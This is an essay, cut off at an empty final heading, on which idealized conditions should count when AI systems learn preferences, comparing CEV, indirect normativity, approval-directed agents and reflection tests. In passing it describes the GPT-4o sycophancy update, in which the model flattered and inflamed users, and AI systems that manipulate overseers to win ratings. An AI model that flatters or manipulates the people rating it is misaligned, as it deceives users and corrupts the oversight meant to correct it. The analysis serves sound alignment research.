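# Which Hypothetical Conditions Make a Person's Idealized Endorsement Count in AI Preference Learning

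## What it means to rely on what a person would endorse

Preference learning means training or steering an AI system by inferring what people want from their choices, ratings or statements. But people choose and rate in a hurry, with partial knowledge and sometimes under pressure, so several proposals would have AI systems aim for idealized endorsement instead. This is the approval a person would give to an option under specified hypothetical conditions that improve on their actual ones.

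Philosophers have long used the idea, above all in full-information accounts, which hold that what is good for a person is what they would want, or want themselves to want, if fully informed. In AI, the best-known version is coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that a powerful system act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better. Developers also use the idea in working products. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document Anthropic uses to shape its Claude models, accepts a user's reliance on the model when it is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection".

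What a person would endorse depends on the hypothetical conditions we imagine them in. The same person might endorse one thing after a night's sleep, another after a year of study, and a third under hypnosis. A condition is admissible if the person's endorsement under it is evidence of, or settles, what an AI should do for them. Some conditions are admissible and others plainly are not, but it is hard to say which are which, and why.

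### From ratings to a trained system

The standard preference-learning method for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrate it with an example in which someone asked several models who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking recent sources because political positions change. The person preferred the Ramaphosa answer.

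Developers collect a great many comparisons like this and fit a reward model to them, a program that gives each answer a score *r*. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, is that the chance of a person preferring answer *a* to answer *b* depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make people's recorded choices most probable. The predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change them. The reward model therefore learns how answers compare, but not whether any of them is good.

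Then comes the training proper. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training process makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the system close to its earlier behaviour, since the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement and a system that optimizes hard against it will find its weak spots. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train on the comparisons directly. Developers also use synthetic data generated from written specifications, though human feedback keeps a central place, as Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's in Charge?*

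An AI system that infers a person's preferences and acts on them, called a learner here, can also infer those preferences from behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner observes what someone does, assumes they act more or less effectively to get what they want, and infers their goals. Many different goals fit the same behaviour, so the learner needs further assumptions about what the person believes and how well they reason.

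Either way, the record contains little information. The South African comparison shows that somebody picked the Ramaphosa answer, but not whether they knew who the president was or just liked the longer and more careful reply.

### Two ways that actual approval misleads

In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025) imagines a shopper, Ben, who takes a can of anchovies off the shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. If an AI has already learned that he hates anchovies, it has good reason to suspect a mistake, and nobody would defend bringing him more. De Font-Reaulx also describes a harder case, in which a man wants to smoke only because he believes that smoking will hardly affect his health. The man's desire is real but rests on an error, and de Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should serve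 it. Economists who measure welfare by how far people get what they prefer face the same problem, because false beliefs can lead even self-interested people to prefer what is worse for them, as Hausman and McPherson (2009) point out in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*.

Approval can also mislead when the person has no false belief but soon disowns the wish. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found a cluster of about 50 instances in which people sent lovers, relatives and former partners messages that the assistant had drafted or coached. Many regretted it at once, and some wrote, "It wasn't me". They had asked for the words and chosen to send them. A learner that treated the request as conclusive evidence of what they wanted would have counted each instance as a success.

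In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that those with signs of a user adopting a false belief received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, while those in which users had acted against their own values received a much lower share. Part of this difference comes from the method, since the researchers often identified the second kind of case by the user's own regret. Still, it suggests that relying on people's later judgments will catch some errors and miss others. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes measuring how much a person still supports a course of events when they look back on it from the preferences they end up with. That measure would register the messages users regretted, but on its own it would not detect the error when a user left the conversation believing in a conspiracy and still believes in it.

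*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In small trials, users seemed to like the new version. But it also flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after release. The ratings were one of several changes that OpenAI thinks jointly weakened the main reward signal, so the episode doesn't isolate their effect. It does show that a developer can correctly find that users like a model and wrongly conclude that it should be released.

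### The form of the claim

Every appeal to idealized endorsement has the same shape:

> Person S would give verdict V on option x under conditions C.

Ordinary preference learning also fits this schema. S is the rater, x is an answer, V is the judgment that x is better than the other answer, and C is whatever state the rater was in when making the comparison. Choosing not to idealize is therefore also a choice of C, and it needs to be defended like any other.

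An invented case shows what C includes. Ana, who is 68, tells her AI assistant to lend most of her savings to her nephew's business. She has not seen what the business owes. She is tired, her nephew has pressured her, and she heard his side first.

Each of these facts bears on a different part of C. The unseen debts concern *information*, which covers what Ana knows about the loan and its alternatives. Her tiredness affects her *capacity* to understand, weigh and communicate this decision at this time. The nephew's pressure is *influence*. Hearing his side first falls under the *order and length of reflection*, because what people hear first may affect how they interpret the rest, and they may reach a different conclusion after a month's thought than after an evening's.

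"What Ana would want if she were informed" does not describe a single hypothetical, because her answer may also depend on the circumstances in which she gets the information. She may well answer differently if she reads the company's accounts alone on a Saturday morning than if she reads the same accounts at midnight with her nephew beside her.

When people don't state C, they can easily argue without noticing that they have different conditions in mind. The nephew could say that Ana would agree if she understood the business, and a cautious friend could say that she would refuse if she saw the debts. Both could be right, and neither claim establishes which condition should matter to the assistant.

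We need to specify V just as carefully, because it depends on which question we ask. We could ask whether a rested, well-informed Ana would lend the money herself, or whether she would want the actual, tired Ana to lend it tonight.

### What the assistant could aim at

Idealized endorsement is one of several things an AI system might track. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six, which soon diverge in Ana's case.

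| Target | What the AI does | What Ana's assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | Sends the money |
| Expressed intentions | What the person means by that | Sets up a loan with terms of repayment, since she said "lend" |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour suggests they prefer | Follows the pattern of her past spending and lending |
| Informed preferences | What they would want if rational and informed | Does what she would ask for after seeing the debts and thinking it through |
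| Interest or well-being | What is objectively best for them | Protects her security, health and family ties, whichever choice does that |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, by the individual's or society's lights | Weighs her good together with her right to decide and what others can claim |

An assistant that takes instructions literally can give people what they asked for but didn't want, as happened to King Midas. Following their intentions is better, but a person can intend something foolish or misinformed. Revealed preferences are attractive because a learner can observe behaviour. Gabriel objects that people prefer things that harm them, that some of their preferences are about how other people should live, and that those who have had little learn to want little. Behaviour is also a reliable guide only to the kinds of choices people actually face. Few people lend out most of their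 savings twice, so Ana's assistant may learn little about this loan from her history.

Informed preferences are an idealized endorsement in which C has only two conditions, that the person is rational and that they are informed. Gabriel thinks this would remove many errors that come from ignorance and bad reasoning, but sees two problems. First, the learner has to correct the preferences it observes, so it can no longer simply read what people want off the data. Second, on a view Gabriel takes from Hume, full information and sound means-end reasoning are compatible with any goal, including harm to oneself or others. A richer notion of reason might rule out worthless goals, but philosophers disagree about which goals those are. Gabriel's C also has no condition that directly concerns influence, so Ana could study all the accounts, reason without error, and still give in because her nephew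 is standing in the kitchen.

Focusing on interests avoids some of this difficulty, since people agree more about the core of a good life (health, security, relationships, some control over one's affairs) than about what reason requires. But something can be in a person's interest without their being entitled to it, as when a thief benefits from stealing. Gabriel favours principles that combine a person's own direction with objective limits, but grants that someone must then choose those principles.

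Other critics want to align AI with something other than preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject the assumption that preferences represent human values adequately. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces that assumption to the economic theory of revealed preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align an assistant with standards that suit its social role and that everyone with a stake has negotiated and agreed to. This makes only a limited difference in Ana's case, because standards for anyone who handles another person's money have to specify when the client's word is enough. It is hard to see how they could do so without taking into account what she knew, what state she was in and who had been trying to influence her.

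### Evidence of the good, or what makes it good

Suppose the assistant could find out what Ana would say if she had seen the debts, slept well and got away from her nephew. We might care about her answer for two quite different reasons.

Ana's verdict on the loan might be *evidence* of whether it is good for her, a fact that does not depend on her verdict. Her verdict is a useful sign of that fact because she knows her own life better than anyone. Or her verdict might be *constitutive*, meaning that the loan is good or bad for her because of what she would say. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, defends this stronger claim that the right sort of desire "grounds, not merely tracks" what is good for a person. Sobel gives the example of someone who has no wish to eat pineapple but would love the taste if they tried it. Both views can agree that pineapple would be good for this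 person. On the evidential view, the informed desire is a sign of a benefit that is there anyway, perhaps the pleasure, while on the constitutive view the informed desire is why it is a benefit.

The difference matters for C. Sobel reports an analogy from the philosopher David Enoch, who opposes the constitutive view. Someone who wants to know the time has reason to put a fresh battery in their watch, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading *determined* the time, accuracy would be no reason to change the battery. So on the evidential view, a condition is justified if it makes the person's verdict more reliable, as rest and a look at the accounts probably do for Ana. Defenders of the constitutive view have to justify the same conditions in some other way, because on their view there is no independent fact for the verdict to get right or wrong.

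The economist and philosopher Daniel Hausman firmly defends the evidential view. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare* (2012), he argues that satisfying even informed and rational preferences does not constitute well-being. In *Preferences in Welfare Economics* (2012), he argues that it can still be evidence of well-being, whatever the true theory of well-being is. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, sets out the three assumptions that the evidential view needs: the person has true beliefs about the alternatives, judges competently what is good for them, and is choosing with their own good in mind. Ana lacked true beliefs about the alternatives when she gave her actual instruction, and her competence to judge was doubtful. Seeing the debts and getting some sleep would help with both.

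Neither would address the remaining assumption. Ana may see exactly what the loan will cost her and make it anyway because she loves her nephew. Her verdict is then poor evidence about her own welfare, however good the conditions in which she gives it. Constitutive accounts also have to allow for cases like hers. Sobel notes that they have traditionally allowed some of a person's informed desires to be unconnected with that person's good, so that informed self-sacrifice is possible. It may still be right for the assistant to do as Ana says, but the reason would be that the money and the decision are hers, not that the loan is good for her.

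Hersch raises another objection to Hausman. Hausman relies on platitudes about well-being, such as that illness makes people worse off, to judge when choices are good evidence. But the same platitudes also support other measures, including life-satisfaction surveys and health statistics, and when these conflict with people's choices, the evidential view gives choices no special standing. Hersch is writing about public policy, but the objection also applies to a learner. Suppose Ana's assistant is confident that she would approve the loan even after rest, full accounts and a month away from her nephew, and equally confident, from records of similar loans, that it will leave her poor and unhappy. On the evidential view, her predicted approval and the records are both evidence about her good, and the records might outweigh her approval. On the constitutive view, the records matter only as something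 to show her before she answers. If she has already taken them in and still approves, and if her approval is about her own life and not a sacrifice, then the loan is good for her, and the only remaining dispute is whether those were the right conditions.

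## The hypothetical conditions that AI proposals specify

Before we can ask whether Ana would approve the loan under the right conditions, we have to say which version of Ana we are asking. AI researchers have proposed widely different answers since at least 2004. The proposals range from consulting people who have learned and grown so much that their present selves could no longer understand them to consulting people for about as long as it takes to read an email.

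### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly guesses that it is there. In a sense he still wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his *volition*. A friend who knows where the diamond is can work out Fred's volition by imagining what he would ask for if he knew that one fact. In the proposal, a superintelligent AI would do the same for all of humanity and act where the results agree.

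The AI starts from people's actual minds, which it knows from brain readouts or approximate models. Yudkowsky gives a formula for changing those minds, in what he calls "poetic terms".

One condition is that people know more than they do now, as Fred would if he knew about box B and Ana would if she had seen the debts. Some people resist even learning more. Fred might refuse to consider that the diamond could be in box B, refuse to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and still be indignant when box A turns out empty. Yudkowsky calls a volition that contradicts itself in this way *muddled*.

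Another of Yudkowsky's conditions is that the person had "thought faster". With another week's thought, someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky extends the phrase to cover thinking better as well as faster, including whatever a person could do with more neurons.

The next change is to suppose that we "were more the people we wished we were", which goes beyond facts and reasoning. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts others, when he is really rationalizing his hatred of Steve. But Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If the AI modelled a Fred with less hatred, that Fred would be horrified by the plan, so the murder is not part of Fred's volition. In this case, Fred himself wants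 the change that the AI models. It is less clear what the AI should do when aspirations conflict, as they would if Ana wished she were more generous and also wished she could say no to her family. Yudkowsky accepts that some people are undecided about whom to become, which he notes may make their volition harder to predict.

Finally, people should have "grown up farther together". Yudkowsky does not want the AI to predict who we would become if we made our decisions "alone in a padded cell", because people develop through dealing with each other and some social forces make them nicer. This is the only part of the formula that deals with influence, and it allows it. The only limit is that extrapolated humanity may judge some cultural forces not worth including, such as the most appealing trash-talk television. The people shaped by these forces therefore also decide which ones to include, and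 Yudkowsky gives them no standard for deciding. Ana would presumably grow up with her nephew, among others.

The remaining clauses cover when the AI should act and how the method can be revised. Where humanity's course depends on decisions it hasn't made yet, the AI should leave options open. Where people disagree, it should weigh how strong and clear their wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong wish of 10% of humanity might counter a muddled preference of 60%. It should also extrapolate people as they would wish to be extrapolated, checking whether Fred wants a desire included before working out what the resulting Fred wants. Humanity could eventually replace the whole method, but programmers would have to supply a fairly good one at the start, because asking humanity how it wants to be consulted already requires some way of consulting it.

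Yudkowsky also measures how far the hypothetical person has moved from the real one. This *distance* is roughly how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as they are now. At short distance they would readily agree once they heard the explanation, at medium distance they would first need long education and argument, and at long distance they would find the volition incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks that people acting for their friends should keep to short distances, and that if Fred says, "I've heard the argument and I still disagree," his friends should accept his answer.

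In Yudkowsky's proposal, an AI may look further ahead, but it should use what it finds more to rule out actions than to choose them. Suppose our remote future selves have an 80% chance of attaching huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may not be a good reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably is a reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecake we have. Later in the same essay, he makes these rules about influence optional, because they could make it too hard for humanity to adopt a better method.

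Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, omits growing up together and reduces the changes to three: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge, with some extra self-control. It also says an AI shouldn't just predict what people will think in a thousand years, because the AI itself would affect their opinions, and if it did nothing, people might by then have blissed themselves out while trying to modify their own brains. A change of mind therefore counts only if it happens in a suitable way, such as by learning a fact or hearing more arguments.

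This is only the beginning of a theory of admissible conditions. Arbital describes even "know more" as value-laden, and leaves open which parts of a person should control the others. The way someone learns a fact can matter too. For example, a person might prefer onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. If we explained that these preferences are circular and asked again, their answer might depend on the explanation. Arbital suggests falling back on something simpler in this case, such as letting them pick their own toppings and making sure nothing is poisonous.

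### Indirect normativity

A goal expressed in poetic terms leaves much for the AI to interpret. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to specify a goal precisely. Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for describing what is good by describing how to find it out. To Christiano's knowledge, the result was the first precise goal that would not *obviously* lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. Christiano did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

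The definition takes a mathematical description of one person's brain, based on brain-imaging data, and places this simulated person in an imaginary environment with unlimited computing power. In Christiano's short summary, *Formalizing value extrapolation*, the AI adopts "whatever values it eventually decides on", where "it" is the simulated person. More exactly, the simulation outputs a number, and the AI tries to make that number high. The AI can do this by reasoning about what the simulation would output, without having to run it. It could conclude, for example, that the person would give a low number to a world full of torture.

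Everything else is up to the simulated person, and readers of the summary found many ways this could go wrong. One pointed out that a person shut in a box for life to answer a moral question might become resentful or mentally ill, and answer wrongly out of spite. Christiano replied that the person would probably begin by making a very pleasant place to live and creating some company, perhaps by copying themselves. But their early choices about this world could affect all their later ones. They might enjoy the company so much that they put off the task indefinitely, and they would have to find a way to keep a whole society's values from drifting. Another reader thought the simulated person might be selfish and direct the AI to serve the simulation instead of us.

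Another problem, which Christiano noticed, is that the person would soon realize they were in a hypothetical. A condition meant only to give them time and resources would therefore also give them new information, which could change their moral views, starting with their view of how much people in hypotheticals matter.

The simulation limits outside influence more strictly than coherent extrapolated volition does. Nobody from the real world can enter it, and one reader argued that the program should take no input from the AI either. But the isolation begins only when the person is scanned, so if we scanned Ana tonight, the simulation would include the effects of her nephew's pressure on her.

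Christiano later worried that people living so unlike real humans might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours, and described a version with smaller steps. Today's Ana would judge only what happens to her over the next 24 hours and whom she trusts to judge after that. The default delegate is tomorrow's Ana, who chooses the next one, and so on until a much later delegate understands enough to judge long-term consequences. Each person approves the next step, which is a form of *ratification*. The delegates would be people living ordinary lives in futures that the AI is considering. Christiano saw that a delegate who realizes something went wrong in their past may not want to report it, because the AI would then choose a different history and the delegate would never exist.

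### Approval-directed agents

In 2014 Christiano suggested asking people about actions instead of about the whole future. In his example, an AI called Arthur works for a person called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano calls an AI that chooses this way *approval-directed*.

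Christiano gives Hugh time to think but otherwise leaves him much as he is. Very long reflection might change Hugh's priorities in surprising ways, so a few hours at his desk under completely normal conditions seemed safer. Those hours would probably help with Ana's tiredness and might let her consider the other side of the story. They would help with her nephew only if her normal conditions don't include him.

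Because Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to Hugh, it may pass over a brilliant plan that Hugh can't appreciate. But its mistakes should do less damage. If Hugh were apathetic and rated everything carelessly, Christiano expected Arthur to work halfheartedly rather than energetically pursue a distorted version of Hugh's values.

Arthur's choice also depends on what the ratings mean. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and taking a detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives across. These ratings show which action is best but not how bad a mistake would be. If Hugh instead gave the detour 0.995 when the bridge was sound, because it takes only a little longer, its expected rating would be about 0.995 and Arthur would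 take it. Hugh has the same knowledge and the same time to think in both cases, so Arthur's choice changes only because Hugh understands the question differently.

Christiano also tried to remove one motive for manipulation. Suppose Hugh would rate action X 0.5 and action Y 0.6, but taking X would make him raise all his ratings by 0.2. An AI that maximized the rating it actually received would choose X, because it would get 0.7 instead of 0.6. Arthur compares the ratings Hugh would give both actions in the same state of mind. Y is 0.1 ahead whether or not Hugh's ratings have gone up, so Arthur chooses Y.

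Some dangers remain. Hugh has to consider a description of each action, and critics pointed out that a powerful enough search could find actions whose descriptions alone would persuade him to approve. Christiano's partial answer was to keep the set of possible actions small. Hugh might also approve of an action that manipulates him, and Arthur would then take it.

### Keeping the AI out of the answer

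Stuart Armstrong, who has proposed synthesizing a person's preferences from their many partial judgments, gives the hypothetical person hardly any time. Most of our preferences are out of mind at any given moment. Someone concentrating on an explanation isn't thinking about their politics or their taste in music, but a friend's question would bring these to mind at once. Armstrong calls a short intervention of this kind a hypothetical. It could be a question, an email or something on a background television, and the person doesn't have to answer, as long as it makes them think of a situation and judge it.

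Armstrong represents the judgment as a function *J* that compares two imagined states of affairs, *a* and *b*:

J(*a*, *b*) = −J(*b*, *a*)

The sign of *J* shows which state the person prefers, and its size shows how strongly. For most pairs *J* has no value, because the person has never compared them. The AI must estimate which judgments each possible intervention would bring out. It can't try every intervention on a real person, because there are too many and each one might affect the next.

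A *one-step hypothetical* raises an issue that the person hasn't considered before. Armstrong's examples include the trolley problem and whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. The intervention has to be short and the first within a short period, perhaps a week. Otherwise the AI could lead the person through a series of questions and end up changing the values it was supposed to discover. Armstrong describes this as a minimal first step towards coherent extrapolated volition, in which the person becomes no cleverer and meets just one new question.

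The brevity limits the AI's influence but doesn't eliminate it, because somebody still has to choose the words. Armstrong expects different phrasings, times and questioners to bring out different judgments. In Ana's case, "What if the business fails?" and "What if your nephew fails?" might get quite different first reactions. When a reader asked whether the questions reveal preferences or force people to invent them, Armstrong answered that they do a bit of both. Another reader objected that someone may prefer an apple today and an orange tomorrow, which seems to break the rule for *J* unless the description includes the time. Armstrong's formalism can include the time, but the reader worried that we may overlook other conditions that matter just as much.

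Trott's *Alignment* has another way to keep the AI from influencing what the person endorses. Trott thinks alignment is difficult because we are trying to control something that can manipulate us, and proposes that the AI do what a chosen person, as they were *before* superintelligence, would have wanted after thinking about it carefully for a while. A superintelligent AI can't manipulate someone in the past, but other people or weaker AI systems could already have manipulated that person. "A while" could also mean a weekend or a decade, and whoever builds the AI chooses the person.

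Commenters told Trott that this was coherent extrapolated volition for a single person, and raised the familiar objections to it. A person's mood on hearing an argument might affect whether they trust it, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that different people would end up with similar values after reflection. One commenter suggested idealizing the person less. Someone twice as clever, with ten times as much information and time to think, might give a fairly stable answer even if their answers never settled with further improvements.

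### The test in a published rulebook

None of these designs describes how today's assistants work. Askell and colleagues set a much more modest reflection test in Claude's constitution: "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection". Their example is someone who asks for a piece of code and may not want to learn how to write it. The situation is different if the user has said that they want to improve their own abilities. Claude can support someone who relies on it emotionally, but it should also show that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

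The hypothetical in this sentence specifies only that the person reflects, not for how long or with what information. It also refers to "a person" rather than this user, although in the examples the answer depends on what the particular user has said or what Claude can reasonably infer. The person judges a form of reliance, which is easier to assess than a possible future for humanity, since most people could say whether they mind depending on someone else for code.

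Askell and colleagues also say that Claude should not assume too much about what a user "really" wants, and that it should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. These limits keep Claude's guesses closer to Yudkowsky's short distance than to any more ambitious extrapolation.

Askell and colleagues discuss manipulation just after the reflection test, but not as part of it. They list it with flattery, fostering isolation and enabling unhealthy patterns as things that people often see as "corrosive", and paternalism and moralizing as disrespectful. This matters when users have come to rely on an assistant because it flattered them. On reflection, these users might well endorse their reliance, so it would pass the test. Ruling it out requires the separate objection to flattery, which concerns how the reliance came about, not what the user now thinks of it.

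In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want users to decide for themselves whether an AI should look past their immediate wishes. A user could authorize a system to help align their immediate actions with their higher-order goals, which the paper calls consented guidance, or choose a system that follows instructions. If somebody else defines or enforces the goals, the paper calls it technocratic imposition. This approach relies on Ana's own decision instead of a prediction about her, but we then need to know the conditions under which she made that decision. For example, she could authorize an assistant to help her be more generous while her nephew was suggesting the wording.

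### Which influences the proposals exclude

Of the five hypotheticals compared below, all but Armstrong's give the person more knowledge or more time to think. The proposals specify much less about who may influence the person, and when they do exclude an influence, it is usually the AI's own, because their designers were worried about powerful AI systems. No proposal directly addresses the pressure Ana's nephew has already put on her. Yudkowsky's clause about the people we wish we were comes closest, but it would help only if Ana wishes she were harder to pressure.

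| Proposal | Who judges what | Added knowledge | Added thought or ability | Influence excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition | Humanity judges what an AI should do | Yes, with no fixed limit | Faster and better thinking, and a character closer to the one people wish they had | Only cultural forces that extrapolated humanity rejects |
| Christiano's indirect normativity | One simulated person judges what the AI should value | Whatever they can work out with unlimited computing power | Unlimited time | Everyone in the real world, but only after the scan |
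| Christiano's approval-directed agents | One overseer judges a single action | Whatever they learn while considering it | Perhaps a few hours | The action's own effect on the ratings |
| Armstrong's one-step hypotheticals | One person judges a new question | Only what the question tells them | None | Long or repeated intervention by the AI |
| The reliance test of Askell and colleagues | "A person" judges a form of reliance | Not specified | Reflection of unspecified length | None in the test itself; a nearby passage calls manipulation and flattery corrosive |

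## What could justify one hypothetical condition over another

Ana might change her mind about the loan after a night's sleep or under hypnosis. Almost everyone would consider only the sleep an improvement. The evidential view can explain this, since sleep probably makes her a better judge of the loan and hypnosis doesn't. Defenders of the constitutive view need another explanation, and it isn't obvious that they have one.

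### Enoch's challenge

David Enoch made this point in *Why Idealize?* (2005) with the analogy of the watch and its fresh battery. He directed the argument at every theory that derives value from idealized responses, including theories of morality and of reasons for action.

Enoch thinks that defenders of the view that desires create value face a dilemma. They could rely on people's actual desires, which would fit the spirit of their view but give hopeless answers. Sobel gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. Defenders could instead rely on what people would want if they knew more. This gives better answers, but Enoch thinks they can't justify it without giving up the idea that desires create value.

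Enoch argues that better answers aren't enough to justify a condition. Philosophers could construct many different theories that fit our judgments about particular cases, so a good theory needs something else in its favour. If the developers of Ana's assistant dislike risky loans and keep adding conditions until the Ana in their model refuses one, her refusal would reflect the developers' preferences.

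Enoch also considers an argument from the philosopher David Lewis that idealizing theories may only describe how people already deliberate. When we aren't sure whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it more fully, and we trust the resulting desire more than the one we started with. Enoch answers that people ordinarily assume there is an independent fact about what is good, and imagine things fully in order to find it. He thinks this assumption best explains the practice, even if it is false.

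Enoch concedes that his argument leaves one reply open. A defender of idealization can say that ordinary thinking about value is confused, and offer a replacement that keeps as much of it as possible. Such a revisionary account can keep our trust in informed desires while dropping the belief in independent values that used to explain it. Similarly, someone who thinks that being red is just a matter of how things look to people can still count only how they look in daylight to people with normal eyesight. Enoch's concession is large because, as Sobel points out, many of the best-known defenders of idealization, including Lewis, meant their accounts to be revisionary.

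A revisionary account is less useful to anyone designing an AI system because it takes its conditions from existing practice. That practice is fairly clear about sleeping on a decision and reading the accounts before making it, but people have no settled practice of asking what they would want with more neurons or after a thousand years of thought.

Philosophers still disagree about how much to build into the conditions. In *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, Jurjako (2026) defends a view on which a fact is a reason for someone to act if and only if they are disposed to act on it in conditions where they are rational. He means "rational" in a thin sense, roughly that people take suitable means to their ends, and he deliberately leaves room for people to refine the notion through experience and dealing with one another. What counts as a reason then depends almost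 entirely on how they refine it, because the thin sense alone gives Ana no reason against the loan if her main aim is to please her nephew.

### Sobel's reply

Sobel thinks Enoch has overlooked the best justification. For example, a careful tester trying to find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best would have them cleanse their palate between flavours, make sure they were about equally hungry for each, and change the order in case a trace of toothpaste had spoiled the first taste. The tester could do all this double-blind, so that nobody could steer the result towards the answer they wanted. These precautions clearly improve the test, because they give the taster a more accurate impression of each flavour. They don't assume that the taster has a favourite flavour independently of what they like.

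Sobel justifies the conditions in theories of well-being in the same way. They help the person get the facts right about what an option would be like, which is different from how good it is. Someone who wants a thing under a false impression wants it, in a sense, only as they imagine it. Ben, the shopper who takes anchovies because he thinks they are tuna, is an easy case. Ana's case is harder because she has the right loan in mind but may be wrongly picturing a healthy business when she thinks of it. Sobel grants that someone in her position does want the thing. But if a thing benefits us because we want it, he argues, it is natural to give authority to desires that respond to the thing as it really is. He quotes the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who defined a person's good in terms of what they would desire given "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual".

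Sobel also answers the suspicion that philosophers choose their conditions to get the results they want. Critics often complain that nobody could know much about what a fully informed person would want, and Sobel argues that someone trying to rig a theory would be unlikely to pick conditions whose results are so hard to predict.

Sobel also rejects the idea that actual desires are the natural default, so that any departure from them needs a special excuse. Enoch thinks these theories appeal to people because they tie a person's good to the person as they actually are. Sobel replies that we don't usually feel alienated from the desires we would have if we knew more. Visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, and it would be strange to refuse to ask for fear of ending up with an alien desire. A theory that deferred to all of someone's actual desires would also have to include the ones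 they disown.

Sobel's answer did not persuade Enoch, whose reply, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, starts again from the observation that philosophers who build normative facts out of our responses rarely let all our actual responses count. Still, Sobel does meet the challenge as the watch analogy poses it, since he identifies something that a person would see more accurately under better conditions, but his answer covers only conditions that have this effect. The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that critics and defenders alike have overlooked how different the roles of idealization can be in such theories, and the usual conditions do need quite different defences.

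### Which conditions accuracy supports

*Information* is the clearest case, because seeing the debts gives Ana a more accurate picture of the loan. But Sobel's rationale supports only the information that improves this picture, which may be much less than all the information there is. Ana doesn't need to know the history of banking, for example. Sobel notes that the philosopher Bernard Williams required only that people have no false beliefs, and that Lewis required only that they imagine the options accurately.

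*Experience* also qualifies, since tasting pineapple is the best way to learn what it tastes like. Combining many experiences in one person is harder, because each may change how the next one feels. Sobel himself has argued that someone who has had many first kisses can't learn what another would be like for a person who has never kissed anyone.

The ice-cream tester's precautions suggest that we can also remove distortions left by earlier experiences. Hearing her nephew's side first may have affected Ana much as toothpaste affects the first spoonful. The tester can let the taste fade and start again in a different order, but Ana can't hear about the business again as if for the first time.

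Accuracy is a more doubtful justification for *calm*. If Ana is so anxious that she imagines her whole family will disown her for refusing, calming down will correct her picture. But a person can feel strongly and still see their situation accurately. Joe Carlsmith describes a man trapped under a boulder who will die unless he cuts off his own hand. He can't bring himself to do it, though he would want himself to if he could consider the matter dispassionately. He may already know exactly what cutting off his hand would be like, and a more vivid forecast might make him even less willing. We may be right to favor his dispassionate judgment, but accuracy doesn't explain why.

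*Empathy* combines imagining other people's lives more vividly with caring more about them. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a man is about to buy a $10,000 grand piano and knows that giving the money to a malaria charity would save several lives instead. If he imagined those lives more vividly, he would give the money away. Sobel's rationale supports the vivid imagining, as long as the man also imagines owning the piano. It doesn't support making him care more about other people than he does when he sees both options clearly, because that would change his priorities without improving his understanding.

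*Consistency* gets even less support. Someone may believe that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is fine to buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. They have to give up one of these beliefs, but learning more facts need not tell them which. Sobel mentions, but sets aside, another possible defence of idealization, that informed desires are more rational because the function of reason is to discover what is true. This defence would justify giving people more truths, but more truths need not help this person choose which belief to give up.

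The biggest gap concerns influence. If Ana's nephew lies about the business, Sobel's rationale excludes the lie. But if he tells her everything and then stands in the kitchen looking desperate until she agrees, her beliefs about the loan may be completely accurate, so anyone who thinks her agreement still shouldn't count has to object to the pressure itself.

### Three places to look for the rest

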